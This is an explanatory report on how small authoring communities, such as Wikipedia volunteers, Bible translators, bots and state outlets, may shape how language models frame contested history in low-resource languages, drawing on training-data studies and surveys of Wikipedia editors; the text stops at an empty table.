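# Whose viewpoint a language model absorbs when a small community writes most of a language's text

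## What does it mean for a language model to absorb a community's viewpoint?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to predict from a very large collection of writing, and its ability in a given language depends heavily on the writing available in that language. English has an enormous amount, by a great many authors. Other languages have far less, and in some of them a few volunteers, translators or state news outlets wrote much of it. Such a group is a narrow community, meaning one that writes a large share of a language's available text and is small or unlike the language's speakers as a whole.

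The concern is contested history, meaning past events on which national or political communities hold conflicting accounts, whether or not historians disagree. When a narrow community has written most of the text about a war, a model trained on that text may describe the war in the community's terms to readers who don't know where those terms came from. The description may be correct in every fact and still carry the community's framing, which is the choice of names, emphasis, omissions, sources and causes that makes one reading of events seem natural. Inherited framing is framing that comes from a model's training text rather than from a later decision by its developer.

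A language model has absorbed a community's viewpoint if it uses that community's wording more often than it would have if other people had written its training text. This is a claim about the model's output, and it can be true even if the model doesn't believe anything.

### From training text to prediction

Developers train a model in two main stages. The first and longest is pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as training on one task, which is to predict how a document, such as a news article, book or forum thread, continues from a given start. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed.

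That penalty has a known minimum. If a model could represent any pattern at all, the best it could do, as Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, sets out, is to copy the proportions in its training text:

probability of a word after a phrase = (times the phrase appears followed by that word) ÷ (times the phrase appears)

Suppose an invented town, Ostrel, changed hands in 1684, and the training text in one language contains 100 sentences about it, all of the form "the army completed the ___ of Ostrel". Members of one historical society wrote 80 of them and used "liberation". Other people wrote the remaining 20 and used "capture". A model that gives each word a 50% probability has an average penalty (log loss) of 0.69. A model that gives "liberation" 99% has a higher average penalty, 0.93, because it is penalized heavily on the 20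 sentences that use "capture". The lowest possible average penalty is 0.50, which a model gets by giving "liberation" exactly 80%.

That calculation doesn't depend on how many people wrote the sentences, so eighty sentences from one enthusiast count as much as eighty from eighty strangers. The way a model chooses its words can also widen the gap. A model that picks words at random according to their probabilities will write "liberation" four times in five, but one set to choose the most likely word will write it every time, and the word used in the 20 dissenting sentences will never appear.

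Real models only approximate this. Izzo compared the predictions of a family of open models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with counts from their training text. The match was almost perfect for a fifth of a sample chosen to cover phrases of different lengths and frequencies. It was poor for many phrases that occur only once or twice, which the models did not simply memorise, and for some very common phrases that many different words could follow. A two-way choice between "liberation" and "capture" is much less open than those cases, but 100 sentences about a real battle would not share one template, so the 80% is better read as a sign of which word a model would favour than as a forecast of how often it would use it.

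Training may not filter out a slanted account if that account is consistent, though the evidence for this comes from arithmetic and algebra. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) describes small models trained on problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) put 59% of its probability on the correct solution, compared with the 50% expected from copying the proportions in its training data. When all the errors followed a single false rule, it put 48.8% there, in effect an even split. One false rule, built differently, did do somewhat worse against the correct solutions. Still, a community's account of its own past is much closer to a consistent rule than to random noise, because the same names, causes and heroes recur from article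 to article. A consistent account also gains an advantage when dissenters vary their wording. If the 20 dissenting sentences about Ostrel used four different words, five times each, "liberation" would beat its nearest rival by sixteen to one instead of four to one.

### What the English text could change

Models usually train on many languages together. Imagine that the training data also included 1,000 English sentences about Ostrel, all of which called the event a "sack". If the model kept its languages completely separate, its answers in the local language would still say "liberation" 80% of the time. If it pooled all the sentences, its local-language answers would say "liberation" about 7% of the time (80 sentences in 1,100) and the local equivalent of "sack" 91% of the time.

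Between these extremes, each English sentence counts as some fraction *w* of a local one, and the share of "liberation" is 80 ÷ (100 + 1,000*w*). That share is 73% at *w* = 0.01, 50% at *w* = 0.06 and 40% at *w* = 0.1. The weight is a device for this calculation and not a number stored anywhere in a model, but it shows that the dispute over how much passes between languages matters so much because a small change in *w* can change which account is right.

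At least one experiment suggests that a model carries over few plain facts about rarely mentioned subjects from one language to another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that named the subjects of their test questions. The model's correct answers about those subjects in Persian therefore had to come from English or from guessing. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text, transfer was close to the level of guessing. A town like Ostrel would have about that many mentions. However, the experiment tested facts such as where people were born, and wording might transfer differently.

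### What post-training adds

After pretraining, a model continues documents but does not yet answer questions reliably. It can write like many different authors. For example, given the opening of a nationalist pamphlet, it tends to write more of the pamphlet. In post-training, developers then use examples and ratings to shape how the model answers. According to Marks and colleagues, this stage selects and refines one character, the "Assistant", from the many that pretraining made available.

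If that is right, a developer can do a good deal to change how a model describes Ostrel. Raters could reward answers that report both names and say who uses each. But the Assistant still draws its knowledge of the town from pretraining, and a rater who has never heard of Ostrel will see nothing wrong with a fluent, polite paragraph about its liberation. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the essay, adds that post-training grew substantially in scale during 2025 and may eventually leave models less like the characters they learned from text. Researchers would need to measure how much inherited framing survives post-training.

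### Error, framing, omission and opinion

An answer can mislead about Ostrel in several ways, and they call for different checks.

| Kind | Invented answer | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | "The army entered Ostrel in 1694." (The year was 1684.) | Any sound reference work |
| Framing | "The liberation of Ostrel ended eighty years of foreign rule." | A second account, with other names and another starting point |
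| Omission | "The army entered Ostrel in 1684 and rebuilt the bridge." (It also expelled half the townspeople.) | A list of what a full account would contain |
| Opinion | "The taking of Ostrel was the nation's finest hour." | The sentence itself |

By the definition above, omission is one way of framing. It deserves its own row because a fact-checker who checks an answer sentence by sentence won't catch it. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for news media, between bias in how an outlet covers a story and bias in which stories it covers.

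Framing can overlap with judgements and factual claims. Calling an event a "liberation" implies that the earlier rule was illegitimate, which is a judgement, and perhaps also that the inhabitants welcomed the army, which the records might refute. Framing can also be less obvious than the name of an event. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) scores the verbs attached to each side in a war, because an army that "defeated" someone seems powerful while one that "survived" does not. Two accounts could therefore give the same dates and casualty figures but leave a reader with different ideas of who was in charge.

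### How Wikipedia works

Wikipedia matters to this subject because many language models, perhaps all, have trained on it (Johnson and Lescak, 2022, *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*), and because it keeps a public record of who wrote what, which most training text lacks.

Wikipedia consists of more than 300 separate encyclopedias, or language editions. Each belongs to a language rather than a country and has its own editors, rules and administrators. An article in one edition need not be a translation of its counterpart in another. Johnson and Lescak point out that, as a result, the English, French and Arabic editions draw editors from many countries, while the Croatian and Japanese editions are much more closely tied to one country and its social setting. In editions tied to one country, fewer editors are likely to have learned a rival version of the national past at school.

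The main safeguard is the neutral point of view rule. In its English wording, it requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Johnson and colleagues found a page for the rule in 126 Wikipedia editions, and they divide it into tone and due weight. Tone means that editors should not state opinions as facts, or facts as opinions. Due weight means that each view gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources. Editors should also describe a dispute without settling it or adopting a middle position.

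Following the rule therefore produces a fair summary of sources, but not necessarily a fair account of events. A source may be biased and still count as reliable, and editions differ greatly in which sources they accept. If most of the histories that Ostrel's editors can obtain and read use the word "liberation", an editor can apply the rule in good faith and write "liberation".

Enforcement is local as well. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, leaves editorial decisions to volunteers and steps in only rarely, for legal or safety reasons. Administrators are experienced editors chosen by other editors, usually by something close to a vote. They can delete pages, restrict who can change them, and block people from editing. They have no special authority over what an article says, and blocking someone to win an argument counts as abuse. In a large edition, hundreds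 of administrators can watch one another, but the edition in Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia, has only two. A like-minded group of administrators can block the editors who disagree with them, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia.

### The chain from author to answer

Whether a chatbot passes on a community's view of Ostrel when asked about it depends on who writes, what they write, how much of that writing enters training, what the model learns from it, and what the model answers. Each of these needs its own kind of evidence.

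Researchers can use edit histories and bylines to find out who wrote a language's text, then compare those writers with survey or census data on the language's speakers. A small number of writers doesn't by itself show that the text is slanted, since a few careful people can write a balanced encyclopedia.

The content must then be compared with something, but Johnson and colleagues stress that no neutral body of text exists. Xia and Gomez-Zara instead compare editions with one another. Across 158 wars since 1900 and 20 language editions, they found systematic differences in how an edition portrayed the two sides when its own language community had fought. The differences did not always flatter the home side, and some editions portrayed it as having less power than the enemy. When the community had stayed out of the war, the editions' accounts were much the same. This links the differences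 to involvement in the war, but not to a small group of editors.

The next thing to measure is how much of the community's text enters training, which requires access to the training collection or a close copy of it. Counting web pages isn't enough, because developers filter them. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. The filter scored web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web articles, mostly news. With a filter like this, Wikipedia influences the model both as training text and as a standard for selecting other text. The study covered only English, and Wikipedia's effect on selection could be larger in a language with few books or newspapers online.

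The cleanest way to find out what a text causes a model to learn is to change the text and train the model again. Researchers did this in a *Nature* study of state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or selects. Such an experiment needs a control, like the one Oji and colleagues used. When they deleted the sentences about their test subjects, accuracy in Persian fell from 46.6% to 32.4%. When they instead deleted a similar amount of unrelated text, accuracy was 47.2%, so the loss came from the missing facts and not from having less Persian text.

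To study the answers a model gives, researchers have to ask finished models realistic questions many times, and ideally ask the same model before and after post-training. Otherwise, they may attribute wording to the community's text when it came from the developer or from a web page the chatbot had just looked up.

Most of the available evidence is easier to collect. A researcher asks a model the same question in two languages and gets different answers, a result called cross-lingual inconsistency. The chain predicts this result, but it can also have several other causes. The model may have learned fewer facts in one of the languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed one open model through training in 12 languages and found that the frequency of a fact in the training text predicted very closely whether the model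 could recall it (a correlation of 0.93). A model may therefore leave out the expulsion from Ostrel because the event appeared too rarely in the training text, even if the sources had no slant. The slant may also come from the question. If the ordinary local name for the event is "the Liberation", a question translated into that language will contain that name.

"Liberation" may also be what nearly all speakers of the language call the event. The model would then reflect speakers in general, and it would have learned the same word from a broader set of authors. Only evidence about the first link can distinguish this case from the influence of a narrow community.

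Agreement between languages proves just as little. A model that answers "sack" in every language may have learned from a balanced range of accounts, or it may be repeating the English account in a language whose speakers would dispute it.

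## In which languages does a small group write most of the training text?

Commercial developers keep their training collections private, so the best evidence on who writes a language's text comes from open collections. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built one such collection, FineWeb2, from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its roughly five billion documents cover every language the team could identify except English. They counted each combination of language and script separately, so Uzbek in Cyrillic and Uzbek in Latin letters are two of the collection's 1,868 language-script pairs. In 1,320 of those pairs, about 70%, more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia websites.

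Narrow authorship is therefore common, but most of those documents come from the Bible sites, which matters a lot for a question about history.

### Languages known mainly from the Bible

Penedo and colleagues looked for websites that appeared across many low-resource languages (those with little digital text for training, however many people speak them) and labelled the most common ones by hand. The list has about 40 religious sites and four Wikimedia ones. In most languages Wikipedia supplied only a small fraction of the documents, while Bible sites supplied a large part of many low-resource collections. Wikipedia's share was much larger in some languages, which the paper plots but doesn't name. Cebuano and Waray, two languages of the Philippines, are probably among them, because their Wikipedias have about 6.1 million and 1.3 million articles, yet neither is among the 80 largest languages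 in the researchers' dataset, FineWeb2.

Many of the collections behind the 70% figure are tiny. Only 1,226 of the pairs have more than 100 documents, and only 474 have more than 1,000. By subtraction, at least 678 of those 1,226 pairs must get most of their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites. The published totals don't show whether any of the 474 larger collections do.

The software that identifies languages also affects the result. For many languages, the only clean text available to train it was the Bible, so it probably recognises scripture more easily than forum posts. It also labels text as the wrong language. Before a final round of cleaning, some low-resource collections consisted mostly of text in a larger, related language. Even after cleaning, the 80 largest languages include Middle High German, which people stopped speaking around 1500, with 506 million words, most of them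 probably mislabelled.

A Bible translation has very few authors, but it contains nothing about any war of the past thousand years. If scripture were all the local text a model had, it would have none of the 100 local sentences about Ostrel, the invented town whose capture some call a liberation. Its account of the town would have to come from English or another language, even if little knowledge transferred between languages. Translators could still influence the words a model uses for a nation, a foreigner or a conquest, and its account of ancient Israel, whose history is also contested. The list of Bible sites also includes those of Jehovah's Witnesses and the Latter-day Saints, which publish their own teaching alongside scripture. That material seems more likely to affect answers about morals than about twentieth-century borders.

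In many of these languages a model may be unable to give a readable answer. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project, tested translation from English into 1,560 languages using Bible text. Many existing models could interpret the less supported languages but often failed to write anything resembling them. Meta's specialised systems raised the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well" from about 200 to just over 400. For perhaps a thousand languages, then, inherited framing of modern history will become a problem only when models can write them readably. Alastruey and colleagues add that large multilingual collections, including FineWeb2, contain too much formal and religious text and too little dialect and everyday speech, and that collecting more text does not reliably fix this.

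### Large languages, and why topics matter more than totals

In large languages, Wikipedia is a small part of the web. FineWeb2 has 147 million Dutch documents and Dutch Wikipedia has about 2.1 million articles, so Wikipedia makes up at most 1.4% of the Dutch documents. The maximum is 2.1% for Vietnamese and 4.4% for Swedish, and software wrote many of the articles in both of those editions. The Filipino collection is much smaller, at 2.3 million documents, and draws on Tagalog, whose Wikipedia has 51,000 articles, so the maximum is again about 2%. These percentages are rough because they count documents rather than words, but no plausible correction would turn 2% into a majority.

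The small group can also be outside Wikipedia. In one Chinese web collection, documents matching state-coordinated media outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Even a language with millions of authors can have one organised source that produces a lot of text about politics.

A model's wording about Ostrel depends on who wrote about Ostrel, not on who wrote the language's text on other subjects. A group that wrote 2% of all the text could have written 80% of the text about one seventeenth-century siege. Encyclopedias cover obscure events that few other websites mention, so Wikipedia's share of the text on such events is probably well above its share of the whole. FineWeb2's published shares are for whole languages, so they can't be used to measure the difference. The gap should be smaller for a famous war, because newspapers, schools, museums and veterans' groups all write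 about it.

### Repetition and extra weight

A source's share of the collected text can also differ from its share of the text a model trains on, because developers can repeat some documents during training. Developers who care about test scores have a reason to repeat Wikipedia. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which models trained on 745 gigabytes of English web text did only marginally better on standard tests than models trained on 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia. Many of those tests were built from Wikipedia, so the comparison exaggerates how useful it is for other purposes.

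The effect of repetition is easy to calculate. If a developer includes *k* copies of an encyclopedia of size *E* along with other text of size *W*, then

encyclopedia's effective share = *kE* ÷ (*kE* + *W*)

The table applies this to the English sizes above and to the invented language spoken in Ostrel, which has 1 gigabyte of encyclopedia and 4 gigabytes of other web text. The last column shows the result if a quality filter removed half of the other web text.

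| Copies of the encyclopedia | English | Ostrel's language | Ostrel's language, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 6% | 43% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 83% |

English Wikipedia remains a minority of the English text even when it is repeated ten times. In the smaller language, Wikipedia starts as a fifth of the text, and three copies combined with a strict filter make it a majority. If a developer instead repeats all the text in the small language to give that language more weight in a multilingual model, Wikipedia's share within the language stays at 20%, but the local account gains weight relative to the English one.

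Repeating a document up to ten times is realistic. In building FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues searched for near-identical documents, kept one from each group, and recorded how many copies there had been. They then tried repeating each kept document one to ten times, depending on how many copies it had originally had and how often their filters rejected documents with that many copies. In French, documents that appeared only once or extremely often were more likely to be junk, so they got no extra weight, while those with a moderate number of copies got the most. Models trained this way generally did better on tests. Because other sites often copy encyclopedia articles, the method could unintentionally increase Wikipedia's weight.

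### Filters that take Wikipedia as the standard

Simple quality filters, which check measurable features of a page such as how many of its lines end in punctuation, can favour Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues had to set a threshold for each feature in each language, and for two of their three groups of filters they based it on that language's Wikipedia. One method, for example, chose the threshold that would remove 10% of the Wikipedia text. Where a language had no Wikipedia, they used text from the collection that had trained the language-identification software. These filters check a page's form, not its opinions. But they depend on the local Wikipedia being a good sample of the language, and some editions contained so much English that English words got into the automatically generated lists of common local words.

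The other kind of filter learns what good text looks like from examples. GPT-3's filter worked this way, with Wikipedia among the good examples and a random sample of the web as the contrast. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it and used their copy to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

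Scores also varied with subject and style. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The scores did not match independent ratings of how factual a news source was.

A filter of this kind would probably pass a slanted article about Ostrel if it was long, impersonal and written like an encyclopedia entry. It might well reject a short first-person account by a descendant of the townspeople the army expelled. That would matter most in a language with few professional news sites, where rival accounts may appear mainly on personal websites and forums.

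### Editions written by outsiders and machines

Even where Wikipedia supplies much of a language's text, the people who wrote it may not speak the language. In August 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't know Scots had written at least 20,000 articles for Scots Wikipedia, a third or more of the edition. Much of the text was English respelled to suggest a Scottish accent. Editors deleted most of these articles, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. It now has 34,000 articles and three administrators. A model trained on the teenager's articles would have learned little about how Scots speakers see their own past.

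Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but its Wikipedia had almost no local authors. Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to close the edition in September 2025. In Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a committee member explained that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, that most articles were short or unintelligible, and that machine translation had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The content moved to the Incubator, a Wikimedia site for trial editions.

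Closing a Wikipedia edition does not remove its text from copies developers already hold. FineWeb2's snapshots run from 2013 to April 2024, so they all predate the Greenlandic closure by more than a year, and the earlier ones also predate the Scots deletions.

A fluent machine translation is harder for a speaker to spot than nonsense, and it carries over the names, emphasis and omissions of the original. Tatariya and colleagues found that the article on Alexander Fleming in Assamese, a language of north-east India, was mostly a direct copy of the English one. If an article about a war were copied in the same way and an editor then tidied the language, a model would learn the English edition's framing from text that appeared to be local. Someone who later saw the model's answers agree in both languages might wrongly conclude that two communities had reached the same view independently.

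Cebuano Wikipedia has 6.1 million articles, more than any other edition except English. Almost all of them come from Lsjbot, a program by Sverker Johansson that fills in sentence templates and does not use a language model. Only about 245 people edit the site actively, and no other edition comes closer to having a single author. However, Lsjbot writes mainly about living things and places such as rivers and mountains, so its articles contain very little contested history. One exception is that an article about a town has to state which country the town is in, which is a political statement if two states claim it.

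### How much of Wikipedia is repetitive or empty

Tatariya and colleagues filtered every Wikipedia edition except English with methods that developers normally use on messy web pages. They removed text in the wrong script for the language, then identical articles, then near-identical ones. This removed 29.4% of the articles but only 11.7% of the characters, because the repeated articles are short. Nearly all of the removed articles were near-identical ones.

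The losses were very uneven:

| Edition | Articles before filtering | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6.1 million | 80% (near-duplicates) |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% (near-duplicates) |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% (near-duplicates) |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% (near-duplicates) |
| Yorùbá | 33,819 | almost 60% (exact duplicates) |

An article count is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from a Wikipedia edition. Bots wrote an estimated 99% of the articles in Cebuano, 90% in Waray and 68% in Swedish. In Yorùbá, a major language of Nigeria, many deleted articles consisted of a single word meaning "reference".

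To test whether the deleted text was useful, the team trained small models in 50 languages, with and without it, and measured how well they sorted texts by topic. Most scores changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Cebuano score improved by 12% after filtering, while the score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language whose edition had only 13,000 articles before filtering, fell by 0.12. In most editions, a developer can therefore delete the repeated articles without lowering the scores much, and doing so raises the share of text written by people. In Cebuano, about 1.2 million articles would still remain, most of them written by one program.

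Some small editions are good. The audit sorted editions into four tiers by how much text survived, and 113 in languages with the fewest resources reached the top tier. Tatariya and colleagues take this as a sign of dedicated moderators.

The audit measured repetition and stray scripts, so its result doesn't show whether the articles are slanted. An organised group of nationalists who wrote long, original, well-punctuated articles would have lost almost no text to its filters. One would expect to find a small, dedicated group of editors both in a very good small encyclopedia and in one that a faction has captured.

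### Where the premise holds

A model absorbs a small community's account of the past only if that community wrote most of the relevant text and the text deals with contested history. Many languages meet only one of these conditions.

| Languages | Who wrote most of the public web text | Does it cover contested history? | Does the premise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with an active, human-written Wikipedia and little else online | A small number of volunteers | Yes | Yes |
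| Those known online mainly from the Bible | Religious translators | Hardly any modern history | In part |
| Cebuano and Waray, if developers keep the bot articles | Mostly one program | Very little | In part |
| Middle-sized ones, such as Croatian (6.2 million documents in FineWeb2) | Many authors, though perhaps few on a given event | Yes | In part, for some topics |
| Chinese | Many authors, with state outlets prominent on politics | Yes | In part, for political topics |
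| The largest, such as English, Russian and German | Very many authors | Yes | No, except perhaps for obscure events |

The group in the top row matters most here but is the hardest to list. The FineWeb2 paper does not name the languages in which Wikipedia has a large share, and a high share could come from bots, as in Cebuano, or from outsiders, as in Scots. Whether the volunteers' text is slanted depends on who they are, which surveys of editors can partly show, and on what they write.

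Croatian is in the middle of the table, even though its Wikipedia is the best-known case of a one-sided edition. Millions of other Croatian documents are available, so the edition's editors cannot have written most of the language's text. They could influence a model only through particular subjects, repeated copies of their text, or filters.

All of these conclusions apply to public web text, and a commercial model may have trained on a different mixture. The leading developers do not generally publish how much text they use in each language, which sites it comes from, how often they repeat each source or what their filters discard, so outsiders have to infer it. Gururangan and colleagues had to rebuild GPT-3's filter from a written description, and they note that OpenAI did not identify the source of the books it used. Tatariya and colleagues trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek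 further on Wikipedia text and concluded that it had already seen Wikipedia, because its prediction errors were low almost from the start. Such a test can suggest that a source was in the training data, but not how many times the developer repeated it.

The missing information matters most for the smallest languages. A licensed newspaper archive would hardly change the balance of English text, but in a language with only a few thousand web pages, it could outweigh all the other text and replace one narrow community with another as the main source.

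## Who edits Wikipedia, and how do editors differ from the speakers of their language?

Surveys since 2008 have shown that most Wikipedia editors are men, and this is the best-established fact about them. Researchers know less about where a particular edition's editors live and very little about their politics, although politics probably affects how someone describes a war more.

### The latest survey of editors

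The main source is *Community Insights*, a survey the Wikimedia Foundation has run every two years since 2020. The Foundation invites active editors from all its projects, so some respondents work mainly on sites other than Wikipedia, such as the image library Commons. The latest published results come from answers collected in March and April 2024.

According to Wiki Education, an American non-profit that recruits university classes to write Wikipedia articles, 80% of editors worldwide identified as men in that survey, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to say. These add up to more than 100% because people could choose more than one answer. Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia's U.S. editors* (2023) reported 80% men, 13% women and 4% gender diverse for the previous round. A one-point change could easily be chance.

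For the United States, Wiki Education also sets the editors beside the general population:

| Group | Share of US editors | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 16–18% | About half |
| White | 80.3% | 71% |
| Black or African American | 3% | 14.2% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 3.2% | 19.5% |

Few other countries or languages have a comparison this detailed, partly because the Wikimedia Foundation keeps individual survey answers private. In a discussion under Bayer's *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users* (2024) in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, one of the Foundation's survey staff explained that someone could combine the demographic answers with public editing histories to identify a respondent. That risk is highest in a small edition, where an age, a gender and a country might fit only one person. The log for the Foundation's *Community Insights 2024* mentions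 gender figures only for wikis with enough respondents. Small editions, which are the most likely to have a narrow community, are therefore the least likely to have published figures of their own.

Information on editors' age and education is much older. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Editor Survey Report April 2011* (2011) found that the average editor was 31, 61% had at least an associate or bachelor's degree, and 91% were men. A more recent survey covers readers, the group editors come from. In 2023, the Foundation found that 63% of readers were men, 37% of adult readers were under 30, and 56% of those who were not students had at least a bachelor's degree. Editors today are probably also younger and better educated than most speakers of their languages, but the 2011 figures are too old to quote as current.

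Invitations to the Wikimedia Foundation's next survey, *Community Insights 2026*, went out on 16 April 2026, according to its task page. In June the page still listed the analysis as a later stage, so the 2024 results remain the latest.

### Why estimates of the gender gap differ

Estimates depend on whom a survey invites, who replies, and whether it counts people who edit rarely or have stopped.

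The most quoted early figure, that fewer than 13% of contributors were women, comes from a 2008 survey. The Wikimedia Foundation and the United Nations University at Maastricht advertised it on every Wikipedia page, and 179,192 readers and editors chose to answer. Hill and Shaw (2013) point out in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* that this was only about 0.4% of the site's visitors during the survey. Native Russian speakers were also overrepresented, making up 24.3% of respondents even though the Russian edition had only 2.5% of Wikipedia's readers.

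Hill and Shaw corrected part of the error using a Pew Research Center telephone poll, conducted a few weeks after the survey, that asked a representative sample of American adults whether they used Wikipedia. Women made up 49% of the readers Pew reached, but 39.9% of the American readers who answered the notice. Women readers were therefore less likely than men to reply, and if the same was true of women who edited, the survey had undercounted them too.

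A simplified correction uses gender alone. The two percentages imply that a man who read Wikipedia was 1.45 times as likely to answer as a woman who did, so each woman's answer should count 1.45 times. Among American editors, the survey had 17.8 women for every 82.2 men. The weighting raises that to 25.8 women for every 82.2 men, which makes women 24% of the total. For the full correction, Hill and Shaw estimated each person's chance of answering from gender, age, education, marriage, children, immigration and student status, then weighted each person by one divided by that chance. This raised the share of women from 17.8% to 22.7% among American editors, and from 12.7% to 16.1% among all editors.

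The notice had distorted the figures on parents and students as well as gender. The same weights raised the share of editors worldwide who had children from 14.4% to 25.3% and lowered the share who were students from 47.7% to 40.3%. The typical editor had seemed to be a childless student partly because such people had more time to fill in the form.

The correction assumes that women who edit are as reluctant to answer as women who only read, and nobody can check this with these data. Women who persist as editors despite obstacles might be unusually keen to answer, in which case the original 12.7% could be too high. Hill and Shaw consider this less of a problem because the survey also counted people who had stopped editing. The worldwide figure is less reliable than the American one because it assumes that readers elsewhere have the same habits as American readers.

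That wide definition of an editor also makes the 2008 figure hard to compare with later ones. *Community Insights* invites only active editors, so it will find a smaller share of women if women are more likely to make a few edits and leave. In that case, both results could be right. Hill and Shaw's method can't correct the *Community Insights* figures because that survey has no sample of ordinary readers who answered the same questions.

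In June and July 2023, Cruciani, Joubert and colleagues used a banner on Wikipedia in eight languages to invite both readers and editors to take a survey. More than 200,000 people opened the questionnaire, 100,332 began it, and 10,576 reached the end of its 200 questions. In a quick tabulation of the published data, Bayer found a more balanced gender ratio than in the Foundation's editor surveys. This doesn't show that the gap among editors has narrowed, since most people who visit Wikipedia only read it. Bayer also didn't weight the data to adjust for language or for the kind of person who answers a banner. A correction like Hill and Shaw's might be possible with a representative survey of readers in the same languages.

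Language also affects who replies. The Wikimedia Foundation lists 29 languages for its editor survey, and Croatian, Cebuano, Yorùbá, Assamese and Chuvash are not among them. Where there is no translation, the invitation goes out in English, which presumably favours editors who read English comfortably and may know the English edition's account of events. In April 2024 a survey specialist at the Foundation noted that response rates were lower than before on the largest wikis, except the English one, and higher on the smaller ones. The Foundation's weights can correct for the size of each project, but not for differences between the people who answer and those who don't.

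Technical faults can bias a sample without anyone noticing. In September 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation tried a survey tool built into the site, but it failed to record about 20% of editors' responses. The fault seemed mainly to affect people who used Firefox or an ad blocker, and the Foundation went back to sending the survey by email for 2026.

None of these problems is large enough that correcting it would eliminate the male majority. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, describes studies that used better sampling, corrected for non-response, or asked a representative sample of American adults whether they had contributed. Their estimates differed, but all were consistent with most editors being men.

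### A few editors make most of the edits

A survey of editors counts each person equally, but a small share of them writes most of the Wikipedia text a model learns from. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) examined the editing histories of about 450,000 titles in more than 150 language editions from 2001 to 2024, excluding bots. The articles concerned science, cooking, conspiracy theories, or subjects that Wikipedia's editors class as controversial. A small group of editors dominated in each genre.

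*Wikipedia and Westminster* (2020) reports that, of the roughly 42,000 people who had edited English articles about British members of parliament, at most a tenth made 67% of the edits. An edit can change a comma or add a whole article, so this group's share of the words could be higher or lower.

When a few editors make most of the edits, surveys of editors can give a misleading picture of who wrote the text. Suppose women are 14% of an edition's editors but only 5% of the busiest tenth, and that this tenth makes 67% of the edits. Women would then be 15% of the remaining editors and would make about 8% of all edits (5% of 67%, plus 15% of 33%). The same arithmetic applies to any group. If members of Ostrel's historical society were 5% of their edition's editors but half of its busiest tenth, few of them would appear in a survey despite their large share of the edits.

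The number of editors matters as well as their share of the work. In April 2007, near the peak of activity, more than 60,000 people made at least five edits to the English edition, according to *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (2024). By 2023, the monthly figure was 35,000 to 40,000. If the busiest tenth do two-thirds of the work there too, they number about 3,500 to 4,000 people, who are unlikely to all share the same views. A tenth of Cebuano Wikipedia's active editors would be about 25 people.

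Even a huge edition can depend on few people for a specialised subject. About 150 people posted on the English edition's mathematics discussion board in 2023. An obscure siege may attract even fewer, so an edition's total number of editors is only an upper limit on how many people could have shaped its account of the siege.

A busy editor's influence may depend as much on whether other editors keep their changes as on how much they write. In the study of 150 editions, the most active editors had their changes undone less often than others did on science and cooking, but more often on conspiracy theories and controversial subjects. Heavy involvement in a dispute therefore seems to attract opponents, if the edition has enough editors for some to disagree. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) compared 80 English articles with 20 Arabic ones and found less editing,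 fewer reversals and less discussion in the Arabic group. Twenty articles are too few to characterise an edition, and fewer reversals could mean either that editors agreed or that too few people were willing to object.

Administrators are even fewer, and the Scots and Chuvash editions together have only five. In 2024 the Wikimedia Foundation studied why editions have trouble recruiting and keeping them. In an edition with two or three administrators, one person leaving can change who makes the final decision on blocking an editor.

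### Editors per million speakers

The table is a test of whether the languages with the fewest editors per speaker have the narrowest communities, as one might expect. Its speaker numbers are rounded and include second-language speakers of English and Spanish.

| Language | Editors | Speakers | Editors per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
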